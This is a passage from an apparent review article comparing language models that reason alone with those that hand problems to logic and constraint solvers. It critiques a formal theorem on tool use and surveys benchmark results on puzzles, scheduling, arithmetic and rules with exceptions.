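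*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) contains the best-developed theory of why running code helps. Lin and Xu describe language models as "reasoning engines that delegate complex computational tasks to specialized tools", and in an appendix they extend their argument to SAT and SMT solvers. They do not argue that dedicated solvers are unnecessary. The claim that the gains from general code execution carry over but those from solvers do not is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, which their theorem supports only in part.

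The theorem concerns which solutions a model can produce. Let *x* be a problem and *y* a complete response, including the working, any calls to a tool and what the tool returns. A model *p* gives each response a probability *p*(*y* | *x*). Its support is the set of responses with a probability above zero. Its empirical support, written *S*ε(*p*), contains only those that are likely enough to matter in practice:

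*S*ε(*p*) = { *y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ ε }

Lin and Xu start from Wu and colleagues' result that rewarding correct answers in reinforcement learning can change how likely a model's existing responses are, but cannot make it produce a response that had zero probability before training. If tools enlarge the set of responses the model can produce, they remove part of this limit.

Let *q* be a model that writes only text, and let *p* be the same model with a tool. Lin and Xu prove that, for some threshold ε and some family of problems, *S*ε(*q*) is a strict subset of *S*ε(*p*), so the model with the tool can produce everything the text-only model can, and more. The proof assumes that the tool always returns the same output for the same input, that the model need not call it, and that the model has a reasonable chance of making the right call when it needs to.

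The proof has two steps:

1. The model with the tool can write any text-only response by never calling the tool, so it loses nothing.
2. Suppose the answer requires the output of a random oracle, an idealised function that gives each input a random string of *m* bits. The tool can look the string up, but a text-only model has to guess it, with a chance of 1 in 2^*m*. For the correct response *y**, this means *q*(*y** | *x*) = *p*(*y** | *x*) × 2^−*m*. A large enough *m* puts the text-only model below the threshold while the model with the tool stays above it.

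For example, if the model with the tool succeeds half the time and the string has 20 bits, the text-only model succeeds about once in two million attempts. Any threshold between those two probabilities, such as one in a thousand, separates the models.

The conclusion is plausible, but the proof as written does not fully establish it, because its two steps use different definitions of support. The first step establishes inclusion for plain support, where any probability above zero counts, but the theorem is about empirical support, which requires a probability above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a text-only solution appears in 1.2% of attempts. If the model starts calling the tool in half its attempts, that solution could fall to 0.6% and drop out of the set. The second step works only with a threshold, because a lucky guess has a small but nonzero probability.

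A second theorem adds a limit on response length. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python, while describing each check in prose would take at least ten million tokens. Whatever the limit, the prose version will exceed it if the problem is large enough. The theorem only concerns particular strategies, so a text-only model may still reach the answer another way. For instance, it could use a formula to add up the first ten million whole numbers.

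Lin and Xu also tested the idea on mathematics, with the open model Qwen3-8B. On 512 hard competition problems, a version trained to use Python solved 51.3% on the first attempt, against 35.9% for the text-only model. With 256 attempts per problem, the Python version solved 82.0% at least once, against 68.4% for the text-only model. The Python version still led by about nine percentage points on the problems that depended least on computation. However, the Python version had received reinforcement training, and Lin and Xu identify the text-only model simply as Qwen3-8B, so training may account for part of the difference.

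The theorem leaves the main questions about transfer open. It shows what a model with a tool can reach, but not that training on one kind of problem makes the model use the tool well on another. The experiment did not test this either, because it used mathematics for both training and testing. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer Python to Z3, since the proof works with any tool that returns information the model cannot guess. Finally, the problem in the proof needs no translation from English, because the model only has to pass *x* to the oracle, whereas in a word problem it must first work out what to compute.

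### Stronger models will absorb the solver's work

If models keep improving at search, they may need a solver only to check their answers. In *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) took an early step in this direction by training LoGiPT to imitate the solver Pyke. They modified Pyke to print each rule it applied, each name it substituted for a variable and each new fact that followed. They then trained open models of 13 billion parameters on these records. LoGiPT reads a problem in English and writes out the deductions without calling Pyke.

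LoGiPT was developed because small models were bad at formalising. Only 17% of the formalisations that Vicuna-13B wrote for ProofWriter ran. After training as LoGiPT, the same model scored 81.2%, and a version built on CodeLlama reached 89.5%, compared with 79.7% for Logic-LM with GPT-4. But LoGiPT was trained on more than 41,000 ProofWriter examples, while GPT-4 had only a few in its prompt. The result shows that a model can learn to do a solver's work on a narrow kind of deduction, but it doesn't show that the model can search in general.

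*Logic.py* sets out a broader long-term plan to train networks to search the way solvers do. Kesseli and colleagues point out that a solver provides both search and proof checking, that the two can be separated, and that a network might learn the heuristics that solvers like Z3 contain for hard searches.

Reasoning models already do much of this work without being asked. In their later study, Amonkar and colleagues found that 77% of the workings models wrote before their programs contained a complete answer, though the researchers do not predict that solvers will become redundant.

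A model can also take over the search by writing the solver. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* argues that nobody has to trust SAT solvers written by language models, because it is enough to check their results. A solution is easy to check by putting its values into the formula. Checking that no solution exists is harder, because it requires a proof covering every case. In the work on Latin squares that Szeider describes, every negative result came from the symbolic tools, not the language model.

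Szeider's principle for combining language models with solvers is "let the LLM propose, let the solver check". None of these researchers predicts both that models will take over the search and that solvers will only check, so that forecast is also best treated as a hypothesis. Even if it came true, problems would still need to be formalised, because a solver can only check an answer against a formal statement of the problem.

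### Where the views fit together

The formula *f* − *s* makes the views easier to compare. On the general-method view, *f* stays high as problems grow while *s* falls. On the view that only some classes benefit, *f* is also low for many kinds of text, and *s* is already high for many kinds of question. If stronger models come to do the search themselves, *s* will rise until little gain is left. All of this could be true at once. With a solver, models might gain a great deal on large timetables, lose accuracy on simple deductions, and benefit less each year on puzzles of a fixed size.

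Running code and using a solver overlap as well. The solvers that Sun and Meel give their models, including Z3 and OR-Tools, are all Python packages. Szeider's coding agent calls constraint solvers through its only tool, which runs Python. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved all 101 problems in a constraint benchmark, while the best fixed workflow solved about 70%. That difference measures the value of running code and reacting to the results, not the solver gain. The model in such a system can write its own search for a small problem and call a solver for a large one.

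Even the general-method and absorption views can involve mostly the same tools. In *Logic.py*, CBMC uses the validation function to find a grid, but it could also use the function to test a grid the model found on its own.

### Where the views part

The general-method view holds only if writing a problem down is easier than solving it. The estimate of *n* + *d* measures the length of the description, but accuracy depends on getting every part of it right. If a model translates each constraint correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will translate every constraint correctly in 90% of problems with ten constraints, 61% with 50 and 37% with 100. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues found that formalisers lost much of their accuracy as the number of constraints grew. Even a correct description may not be enough. Szeider notes that one extra constraint can cut solving time from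 days to seconds, and that choosing a fast formulation takes expertise.

Researchers also disagree about whether one setup can fit many classes of problem. Pan and colleagues add solvers to overcome the limits of any one, while Ye and colleagues present using a single solver as an advantage. Choosing the solver seems to be the easy part, as it was for the small models that Xu and colleagues tested. However, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* reports that SAT formulas from different sources differ greatly in structure despite sharing a format, and that picking the fastest solver for each formula would have beaten the winner of every SAT competition so far. If solvers benefit from being specialised, prompts and formal languages may too.

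The absorption view depends more than the others on whether a trained skill carries over. Logic-LM and SatLM used models without further training, so a general method could succeed even if trained skills did not transfer. But if a model has to learn solver-like search separately for each class of problem, it has not absorbed the solver's work in general. LoGiPT does not settle this, because its training and test questions came from the same datasets. Sun and Meel test on tasks outside the training domain, but they study only problems that reduce to satisfiability, so success there would not show that the skill extends to other problems.

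Finally, the views differ on how much can be written in a formal language. Pan and colleagues accept that "not all problems can be easily encoded in first-order logic", and expect a wider set of solvers to help. For He and Wang, the obstacle is the English text, whose unstated rules would be just as hard to put into another formal language. Python has the same difficulty, because a program for making a "fair" timetable still needs a definition of fairness. A model can reason in prose without that definition, but a solver then can't check its answer.

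## When a solver beats the model working alone

On logic grid puzzles, models were better at writing a problem out for a solver than at solving it themselves. Results on other problems and with newer models are more mixed.

### One model on three kinds of problem

In December 2025 He and Wang published tests of GPT-4o on grid puzzles from ZebraLogic, on school arithmetic, and on EntailmentBank, a set of questions about what follows from a list of science facts. GPT-4o either reasoned in prose or wrote a program, in Prolog or in Python with a solver library. If the program had a syntax error, the model could retry up to ten times. Two of the arithmetic sets are variants of GSM8K. In GSM-Reversed, the model gets the answer and must find one of the original numbers. GSM-Hard replaces a number with a much larger one, up to seven digits long.

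| Problems | Prose | Python, no example | Python, one example | Prolog, no example | Prolog, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 28.2% | 38.1% | 71.7% | 28.9% | 58.8% |
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.7% | – | 85.8% | – |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3% | 87.6% | 87.5% | 76.2% | 87.8% |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 78.0% |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | – | – | 27.4% | – |

The solver's effect ranges from a gain of 43.5 points on the puzzles to a loss of 54.4 on EntailmentBank, whose facts are in loose everyday English that is hard to turn into rules. But those two figures come from different prompts and languages. The best puzzle prompt included a worked example, and the EntailmentBank prompt did not. Without the example, Python added only 9.9 points on the puzzles and Prolog added 0.7. EntailmentBank also has no Python score, and GPT-4o made considerably more syntax errors in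 Prolog than in Python. A better set-up might well have reduced the loss on EntailmentBank, but it would have to add 54.4 points there to match prose.

The worked example mattered because, without one, GPT-4o tended to write out a method for finding the answer instead of describing the problem. In one arithmetic problem, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, Daisy has $50 more than Samantha, and the three have $400 together. Without an example, GPT-4o's Prolog program calculated Carmen's money as (400 − (25 + 50)) / 3, which left out the fact that Daisy's total also includes Samantha's extra $25. With an example that turned each sentence into a line of code, the model wrote one equation per sentence, and these gave the right answer, $100. Describing a problem is easier than solving it, but the model lost that advantage in the faulty program by doing the algebra itself and leaving the solver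 only a division.

GSM8K and GSM-Hard use the same word problems with only a number changed, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. Without a worked example, using Python lowered GPT-4o's score by 6.9 points on GSM8K and raised it by 6.6 points on GSM-Hard. A seven-digit number makes the arithmetic harder but hardly affects the translation into Python. However, the score with Python still fell from 87.7% on GSM8K to 75.7% on GSM-Hard. Large numbers alone shouldn't cause that drop, and He and Wang do not explain it.

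Puzzle size had a similar effect. With three houses and three attributes, GPT-4o solved 37.5% of the puzzles in prose and 87.5% with Python and an example. With four of each, the scores were 12.5% and 75%. With six of each, they were 0% and 12.5%, so the solver still helped, but the combination also failed on most of the puzzles.

Memory limits also contributed to that collapse. The Prolog version ran out of memory on the eight largest puzzle sizes and scored zero on them. *Logic.py* used a more powerful solver with Llama 3.1 70B, which is about as good as GPT-4o at these puzzles without a solver, and solved 88.9% of the hard ones. GPT-4o with Python solved 62.1%. A poor choice of solver or language can therefore make the method look worse than it is.

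### Reasoning models often do better alone

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and does not reason at length before answering, as reasoning models do, so its unaided scores are weak evidence about newer models. In *A Reality Check*, Amonkar and colleagues tested six models, including four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5. They used 100 problems from ZebraLogic and 100 from each of three sets that resemble everyday planning: scheduling a meeting, arranging a trip through several cities, and meeting friends around San Francisco. Each model answered directly, wrote a Python program, or wrote code for Z3. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

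Even with those revisions, formalising did worse than direct solving in 15 or 16 of the 24 pairings of model and dataset. The abstract gives 15, but the counts in the text add up to 16 (12 of 16 for the reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the other two). The weakest model, Qwen2.5-32B, did better with a solver, much as CodeLlama-13B did on school arithmetic.

On three of the four datasets, direct answers were already good, so a solver had few errors to remove. Trip planning was harder and left a solver more room to help, yet formalising consistently did worse there than answering directly. An unstated rule may have contributed. One problem is to plan a seven-day trip with four days in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, which add up to nine days. The plan works only if a day of travel counts towards both cities, but this rule is missing from the problem. A model that requires the stays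 to add up to seven has read the text reasonably, but its constraints cannot be satisfied. Amonkar and colleagues do not say how many failures came from this rule, but He and Wang blame this kind of unstated convention for losses in arithmetic.

Accuracy also depended on the number of constraints. Amonkar and colleagues compared the fifth of the problems with the most constraints against the fifth with the fewest, leaving out the easy calendar problems. In 10 of 12 pairings, accuracy with Python and revisions was less than half as high on the most constrained problems as on the least constrained. The accuracy of direct solving also fell steeply. The amount of writing needed to formalise a problem may grow like *n* + *d*, as estimated, but accuracy did not hold steady.

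The burden of designing a search in Python can't be the main reason that formalising lost, because Python beat Z3 more often than not.

To find the reason, Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 faulty programs from Qwen3 and GPT-5 by hand. Most faults, including 95% of Qwen3's, were wrongly stated constraints. Missing constraints and wrong calls to the solver were much rarer. Some mistakes were as simple as treating a start time as an end time. Revisions removed most crashes and most "no plan found" results, but not the translation errors that made a program return a wrong plan without warning.

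The prompts probably lowered the formalisers' scores. The one example in each showed the format of the answer but not a problem written in code. In He and Wang's tests, adding a worked formalisation raised GPT-4o's Python score on the puzzles by 34 points. Amonkar and colleagues left out such examples as unrealistic, because writing them takes expertise. That fairly reflects how most people would use a model, but it limits the result to a model with a solver and no specialist help. A system built for the task, like *Logic.py*, might have done better.

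### Solving while formalising

In their November 2026 study, Amonkar and colleagues also measured how much of the solver's work three reasoning models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B) did while formalising. Solver-like text appeared in 85% of the models' workings and made up 24% of all the tokens.

On larger problems, the model did more of the work that a solver should have done for it. On meeting planning, the average working contained 3,873 solver-like tokens for the smallest third of the problems and 10,971 for the largest third. On logic grids, the average rose from 532 to 4,148.

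Solver-like working did not make the programs noticeably better or worse. Amonkar and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, allowing for differences between models, datasets and languages. When the solver-like share of the working was ten percentage points higher, accuracy was 0.7 points higher, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) were influenced by the answer the model had already reached in its working. Besides the 47 that only printed that answer, 88 hard-coded some of its decisions, for example by calculating the time of each meeting but visiting friends in an order the model had already chosen. The other 28 did search, but used a tie-break or search order that led back to the same answer.

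Taking an answer or some decisions from the model's working has no visible effect when the answer is right, but it makes a wrong answer hard to correct. None of the 19 programs that printed a wrong answer from the working recovered, and only 1 of the 13 with partly fixed decisions did. Among the 84 programs that searched afresh after the working had gone wrong, 32% found a correct answer, but 37 programs printed the same wrong answer as the working. The most likely explanation is that the model misread the problem once and used the misreading in both places, which an independent search cannot correct.

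Warning the models not to solve the problems in prose reduced the solver-like share of their text by about a quarter. Replacing specific values with placeholders reduced solver-like text far more, from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. For example, if Person2 is busy on Day1 from T1 to T4, the model can still write that the meeting must not overlap with that interval, but it has no actual times to try out. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, though the confidence interval includes zero.

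The biggest improvement was from 66% to 82%, for GPT-OSS-120B writing Python for meeting planning, partly because the model could no longer copy wrong answers from its working. The change made Qwen3.8-27B's workings 54% longer, and in the longest of them the extra text dealt with unusual values that the program might be given. The test covered only these two models and two kinds of scheduling problem, whose values are easy to separate from their structure.

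The placeholder result does not show that describing a problem is easier than solving it, because most of these problems were evidently small enough for the models to solve in prose. When the working reached a complete answer that could be checked, that answer was wrong in only 2% of cases for DeepSeek, 11% for Qwen and 13% for GPT-OSS.

A model can understand every clue in a puzzle and still fail to express the clues in the solver's language. On the logic grids, Qwen solved 95% of the puzzles with Python and 59% with Z3. In 38 of the 100 attempts with Z3, it produced no usable output, mostly because its programs called functions that Z3 does not have. Python's advantage may shrink as models learn the solver libraries better.

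### The largest puzzles

Defenders of solvers could object that these problems are too small. A solver has little to offer when the model can find the answer in a few thousand tokens, so the fair test is on problems where it can't. Skaisgiris and colleagues report scores for the same models on puzzles of very different sizes. The scores below are for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model, and the last two rows come from ZebraExtreme.

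| Possible grids | Alone | With Logic.py | With exact cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10^3 | 99.4% | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| 10^3 to 10^6 | 95.7% | 88.6% | 97.5% |
| 10^6 to 10^10 | 55.0% | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| 10^10 to 10^18 | 6.5% | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| 10^18 to 10^30 | 0.8% | 12.0% | 52.1% |
| 10^30 to 10^50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.8% |

In the table, the model does best alone on the smallest puzzles, but either solver system beats it by a wide margin on puzzles with more than a million possible grids. Puzzle size could explain much of the disagreement between studies, since it changes the result even when the model and solver stay the same.

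With *Logic.py*, however, the gain peaks at 68.5 points and then disappears as the puzzles grow, because on the largest ones the combination fails as completely as the model alone. Every extra clue is another chance for the model to mistranslate. The exact-cover system, which gives the model much less to write, still gains almost 39 points on the largest puzzles. So the reply is correct only for a system whose translation stays accurate as the puzzles grow.

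With gpt-oss-20b, the time the model spent formalising rose roughly tenfold from the smallest class of puzzles to the largest, while the number of possible grids rose by a factor of at least 10^27. This supports the original argument about how the two jobs scale in terms of time, but the argument is weaker on accuracy.

The unaided scores on the largest puzzles also reflect the token limit. When gpt-oss-20b worked alone on ZebraExtreme, it used up the limit on every puzzle before giving an answer. A stronger model with a higher limit would presumably solve some of them, just as o4-mini solved most of Ishay and Lee's hard ZebraLogic puzzles.

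None of this requires search to take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, does take exponential time, but OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, remains open. The hypothesis concerned how running time grows as the hardest formulas become ever larger, so an algorithm can refute it and still be slower than existing solvers on every formula people need to solve. Those solvers could already handle many large 3-SAT formulas efficiently before the refutation, as *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* notes.

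### Recent models with and without code

In June 2026, o3-mini, a model from January 2025, still had the highest unaided score on the ZebraLogic leaderboard, at 91.7%. This is probably because few people were submitting newer models, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what those models can do.

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on other logic puzzles, with five puzzles of each type at each difficulty level. Across ten types, including ones that involve placing tents or dominoes on a grid, GPT-5 solved all 50 trivial puzzles, 38 of the easy ones, 33 of the normal ones and 4 of the hard ones. The four hard puzzles it solved were all of one type. Oddly, it failed all five easy puzzles of that type but solved all five normal ones. The samples are tiny, but the drop at the hard level is too large for chance to explain.

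Later models do better on some puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026 on 50 puzzles from each set, with no worked examples. The models solved almost all the hard puzzles in a set called Snowflake. In many of their failures on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of difficult sudokus, they returned no answer.

The same work reports a network of only about 800,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 sudokus in about 13 minutes on one chip. The network rules out digits and guesses when it needs to, and it left about 1 in 8,000 test puzzles unsolved. A network can evidently learn to search on one kind of puzzle with little training. But this network takes a grid as its input, so it is closer to a learned solver than to a language model that no longer needs a solver.

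Problems with physical quantities can be harder than puzzles for a model working alone. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) asked open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to choose generator outputs and voltages for a power grid. The models met about 55–60% of the constraints, regardless of their size or training.

That average combines very different scores for different constraints. On a small grid with 14 connection points, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B kept every generator and 98.7% of the voltages within their limits, but the power flows balanced at only 7.5% of the points. A model can respect a limit by choosing any number in the stated range, but to balance the flows it must solve equations in which a change at one point affects its neighbours. Bernier and colleagues did not test the models with a solver, so their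 result shows where one could help but doesn't measure how much.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares models with and without access to solvers. It tested twelve models on 39 types of combinatorial problem, such as Latin squares and Golomb rulers. A Golomb ruler has marks placed so that no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. This rule is easy to state, but satisfying it can require an enormous search. The models had to produce a solution or correctly report that none exists. They worked either alone or with up to eight rounds of Python, in an environment that included SAT and SMT solvers.

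| Model | Easier set, alone | Easier set, with tools | Harder set, alone | Harder set, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 91.7% | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 90.2% | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 89.8% | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 91.4% | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.0% | 87.2% | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.7% | 71.8% | 39.5% | 41.3% |
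| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.2% | 71.4% | 39.5% | 36.5% |

For GPT-5.5, the gain grew from 4 points on the easier set to 14 on the harder one, and for Claude Opus 4.7 it grew from 5 to 35. These were leading models in the spring of 2026. Newer models would probably score higher alone, which would shrink the gain on these problems. But Pati and colleagues can generate larger instances whenever a set becomes too easy, so the gain can stay large on the hardest available problems even if it fades on a fixed benchmark.

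The figures probably overstate the general benefit. The harder set contains only problems that at least one leading model failed, which lowers the unaided scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ran without extended thinking, so its 52-point gain partly reflects how little it reasoned without tools. Because the tools included ordinary Python, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a SAT or SMT solver from that of running code in general.

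Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly judged whether a solution existed in 72.0% of cases on the harder set, but gave a fully correct response in only 18.5%. Always answering "no solution" would have scored 30.7%. Sonnet often correctly answered that an object such as a Golomb ruler existed, but then produced one that broke the rules. A solver closes this gap because it returns the object itself.

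Tools did not help every model. With them, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 11 points lower on the easier set and GPT-OSS-120B scored 3 points lower on the harder one, even though both had more room to improve than GPT-5.5. Using the tools well is a different skill from solving the problems. The models with the largest gains often needed several rounds to get a program right, and when Pati and colleagues rescored the recorded attempts with four rounds allowed instead of eight, accuracy fell by as much as 37 points.

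## One system and one formal language across several problem classes

Researchers adapted most of the solver systems described above to one kind of problem at a time, using worked examples or a purpose-built language. That is enough to show that the method transfers, but someone who has a timetable one day and a set of insurance rules the next needs one system for both. Such a system can write every problem in the same formal language or choose from several.

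### One language for puzzles, planning and exceptions

Ishay and Lee had models write every problem in answer set programming. The prompt contains the problem, plus general instructions and a short guide to the language that stay the same for every benchmark. The model can revise its program up to ten times.

An answer set program usually has rules that generate possible answers and others that eliminate the bad ones. In one puzzle with six houses and six occupations, the model wrote this rule:

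```
{ works_as(H, O) : house(H) } = 1 :- occupation(O).
```

The rule makes the solver choose exactly one house for each occupation, but nothing stops it from giving one house two occupations. This is a silent translation error. The solver returned no error message, only an answer in which the person in house 1 was both a lawyer and an architect, and house 3 was a loft, an apartment, a studio and a cabin. But this loop shows the model the solver's answer as well as any errors, and the model responded by adding the missing rules. The next answer was correct.

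Ishay and Lee tested five models on six benchmarks: the hard ZebraLogic puzzles, 100 grids they made themselves (4 × 4 to 12 × 12), sudokus with unusual extra rules, planning problems about stacking blocks in disguised wording, and two sets of questions about rules with exceptions. One of these two sets, MultiLogicNMR, has rules that can lead to several consistent sets of conclusions. A sceptical question asks whether a statement holds in all of them, and a credulous question asks whether it holds in at least one. The scores below are averages over the five models.

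| Benchmark | Models alone | ASP with guide | ASP, no guide | SMT, no guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, hardest | 65.3% | 88.5% | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Grids up to 12 × 12 | 24.2% | 71.3% | 56.2% | 72.2% |
| Sudoku variants | 8.4% | 59.8% | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Disguised planning | 64.2% | 72.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Exceptions, sceptical | 59.0% | 90.5% | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| Exceptions, credulous | 52.9% | 81.0% | 84.3% | 35.0% |
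| BoardgameQA | 84.7% | 82.4% | 82.1% | 60.1% |
| Average | 51.3% | 78.0% | 72.1% | 58.2% |

With the guide, ASP raised the average on every benchmark except BoardgameQA. The gain was largest where the search was hardest, as on other logic grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of the 12 × 12 grids alone and all of them with ASP, using about 25,000 tokens per puzzle in both cases.

BoardgameQA also involves conflicting rules, but the text states which rule takes priority. Ishay and Lee suggest that models can learn a fixed procedure for this, and add that the questions, published in 2023, may have been in the models' training data. The small average loss comes from DeepSeek V3, the only model of the five that doesn't reason at length before answering. Its score fell from 71.3% to 44.0%, while the average score of the four reasoning models rose from 88.0% to 92.0%.

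The solver also changed which models did best. Alone, o4-mini averaged 63.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.3%, but with ASP, Flash averaged 86.9% and o4-mini 82.3%. Ishay and Lee think Flash may be better at writing code and o4-mini at reasoning directly. If so, a model's unaided score poorly predicts how well it will work with a solver.

### What the correction loop fixes

Without revisions, the average with ASP was 54.6%, only about three points above the models alone. o4-mini scored 36.6% on its first attempts with ASP, compared with 63.4% without a solver, and revisions then more than doubled its ASP score. So most of the gain depends on the model revising its program using feedback from running it.

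The loop was much better at fixing programs that didn't run than programs that were wrong. On the three sets of puzzles, 360 of the four reasoning models' first programs had syntax errors, and revisions cut this to 18. The number of programs that returned a wrong answer rose slightly, from 117 to 127, probably because some of the repaired programs had deeper mistakes that the syntax errors had hidden. Another 104 of the final programs had no solution, and these are hard to repair because the solver returns no answer for the model to inspect.

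The model itself decides when to stop, and it sometimes approves a wrong answer. The share of approved answers that were wrong was 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12% for o4-mini, 14% for DeepSeek R1 and 37% for DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3 had the highest share even though it approved answers to only 667 of the 1,000 problems.

### When a new fact should withdraw a conclusion

Ishay and Lee tested the choice of language by replacing ASP with SMT, giving neither version a guide. SMT did better on the logic grids and on planning. Ishay and Lee attribute this mainly to training data, since programmers often use Z3 from Python and ASP is rarer. But on questions about exceptions, SMT did far worse than ASP and worse than the models alone.

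Suppose a text states that birds fly unless they are penguins, and that Tweety is a bird. In ASP, this becomes:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
bird(tweety).
```

Here "not penguin(X)" means that the solver cannot derive that X is a penguin. It cannot derive this for Tweety, so it concludes that Tweety flies. Adding the line "penguin(tweety)." removes that conclusion.

A model can write a similar formula for an SMT solver: for every *x*, if *x* is a bird and *x* is not a penguin, then *x* flies. But the solver can use this formula to conclude that Tweety flies only if it can prove that Tweety is not a penguin, and a lack of evidence that Tweety is one isn't enough. The text is consistent both with Tweety being an ordinary bird that flies and with Tweety being a penguin that doesn't, so the answer is "unknown". The SMT version answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the sceptical questions,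 although this was correct for only about a third of them.

Adding a line to state that Tweety is not a penguin gives the right answer until Tweety turns out to be one, and then the formulas contradict each other. This happens because a new premise can rule out some of the situations that fit the existing premises but can't add any, so a conclusion that was true in all of them is still true in those that remain. This property of entailment, called monotonicity, is desirable in mathematics, where a new axiom should not undo an old proof, but it is a poor fit for everyday rules with exceptions.

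A better encoding can avoid the problem. The model could write that *x* is a penguin exactly when *x* is on a list of known penguins, and that *x* flies exactly when *x* is a bird and not a penguin. While the list is empty, an SMT solver can prove that Tweety flies. When the model reads that Tweety is a penguin, it adds Tweety to the list instead of adding another premise, and the solver starts again from the new formulas. The solver is still monotonic, but changing the translation withdraws the conclusion.

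The same approach can handle rules that conflict. Suppose Ann comes to a meeting unless there is evidence that Bob is coming, and Bob comes unless there is evidence that Ann is. ASP gives two answers, one with only Ann and one with only Bob, so "Ann comes" is true credulously (in at least one answer) but not sceptically (in every answer). The SMT formula "Ann comes exactly when Bob does not" has the same two solutions. Circular rules need extra SMT formulas, because otherwise two claims could each be derived from the other with no evidence for either.

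Ishay and Lee object that such encodings require expert knowledge and must be designed for each domain. That is a fair point about convenience, but the 57-point gap on sceptical questions then reflects how well models write SMT encodings without help rather than what an SMT solver can do. On BoardgameQA, SatLM scored 79.4% with Z3 and a much older model because its prompt included worked examples, while the SMT version without examples averaged 60.1%. Even without a guide, o4-mini reached 80.0% with SMT, but the other three reasoning models scored between 49.5% and 55.0%. A short guide to writing exceptions in SMT might therefore close much of the gap, but Ishay and Lee did not test one.

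### One engine for several kinds of question

An insurer can use the same rules to tell a customer whether she qualifies for a policy, why she doesn't, or which car would give her the lowest premium. *VERUS-LM* (Callewaert, Vandevelde and Vennekens, 2025) has a language model formalise the rules once, then reuses them for many questions. It uses one engine, IDP-Z3, and first-order logic extended with counting and arithmetic. In a simplified insurance example, an applicant must be at least 18, and the premium is a hundredth of the car's value multiplied by a risk factor. The engine can use these two rules to check eligibility, explain a refusal or minimise the premium.

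The system sorts each question into one of eight tasks, including optimisation, entailment and explanation, using a small classifier that Callewaert and colleagues trained on more than 1,000 questions. They report an average accuracy of 92.6%, which counts each task equally. Weighted by how often each task occurred in their test, the accuracy is about 88%. The classifier was least accurate, at 76.5%, on the most common task, working out everything that must be true or false given the rules.

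The test had 115 questions in six domains, such as investment and irrigation. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.7% overall alone and 91.8% with VERUS-LM. One domain used the real definition of body mass index, and another used a made-up one. Gemini alone scored 66.7% with the real definition but 50.0% with the made-up one, presumably because it applied the real formula from its training. With VERUS-LM, the score fell only from 88.9% to 83.3%. So a solver can also help a model apply the rules in the text instead of the ones it learned in training, though about 18 questions per domain is a small sample.

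VERUS-LM did especially well on AR-LSAT, the law-school admission puzzles, whose questions range from what must be true to the largest number of items that could be on sale. It scored 68.4%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-4 with chain of thought. This comparison doesn't isolate the solver's effect, because Callewaert and colleagues took the GPT-4 scores from earlier work and seem to have used Gemini 1.5 Pro for their own system. They also tested VERUS-LM without its corrections, and it scored 50.8%. Fixing syntax errors raised this to 64.0%, and a further check for contradictory rules added 4.4 points.

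When the rules contradict each other, IDP-Z3 can list a small set of them that cannot all be true, which gives the model specific rules to fix. Ishay and Lee suggest a similar feature for ASP programs that have no solution. But the check assumes the original text is consistent, so it could lead the model to "correct" an accurate translation of contradictory testimony.

### Choosing among solvers

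Xu and colleagues gave their system four solvers and let the model choose between them. On a mixture of all their benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 92.1% when it chose the solver and 29.0% when the solver was chosen at random. GPT-4o scored 65.1% when answering directly, or 75.1% if the prompt named the type of reasoning. So 10 of the 27 points that the system gained over answering directly could be gained without a solver, by naming the type of reasoning in the prompt.

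Choosing the right solver did not guarantee a correct answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose correctly 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, but scored only 73.4% on the mixture. Most of its errors were formalisations that the solver could not parse. Each of the four solvers has its own language, and a model may write some of these languages well and others badly.

Choosing the right solver may also be easier in these tests than in practice. The prompt describes four types of problem, and every benchmark belongs entirely to one of them. For the type that goes to Z3, the prompt's instructions are to extract a "trial description" and a "sample description". These fields suit the tests, where every Z3 problem is about whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial, but they would be useless for a timetable. A model can therefore choose the right solver by recognising the style of a benchmark,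 without working out what reasoning the problem needs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are "relatively controlled".

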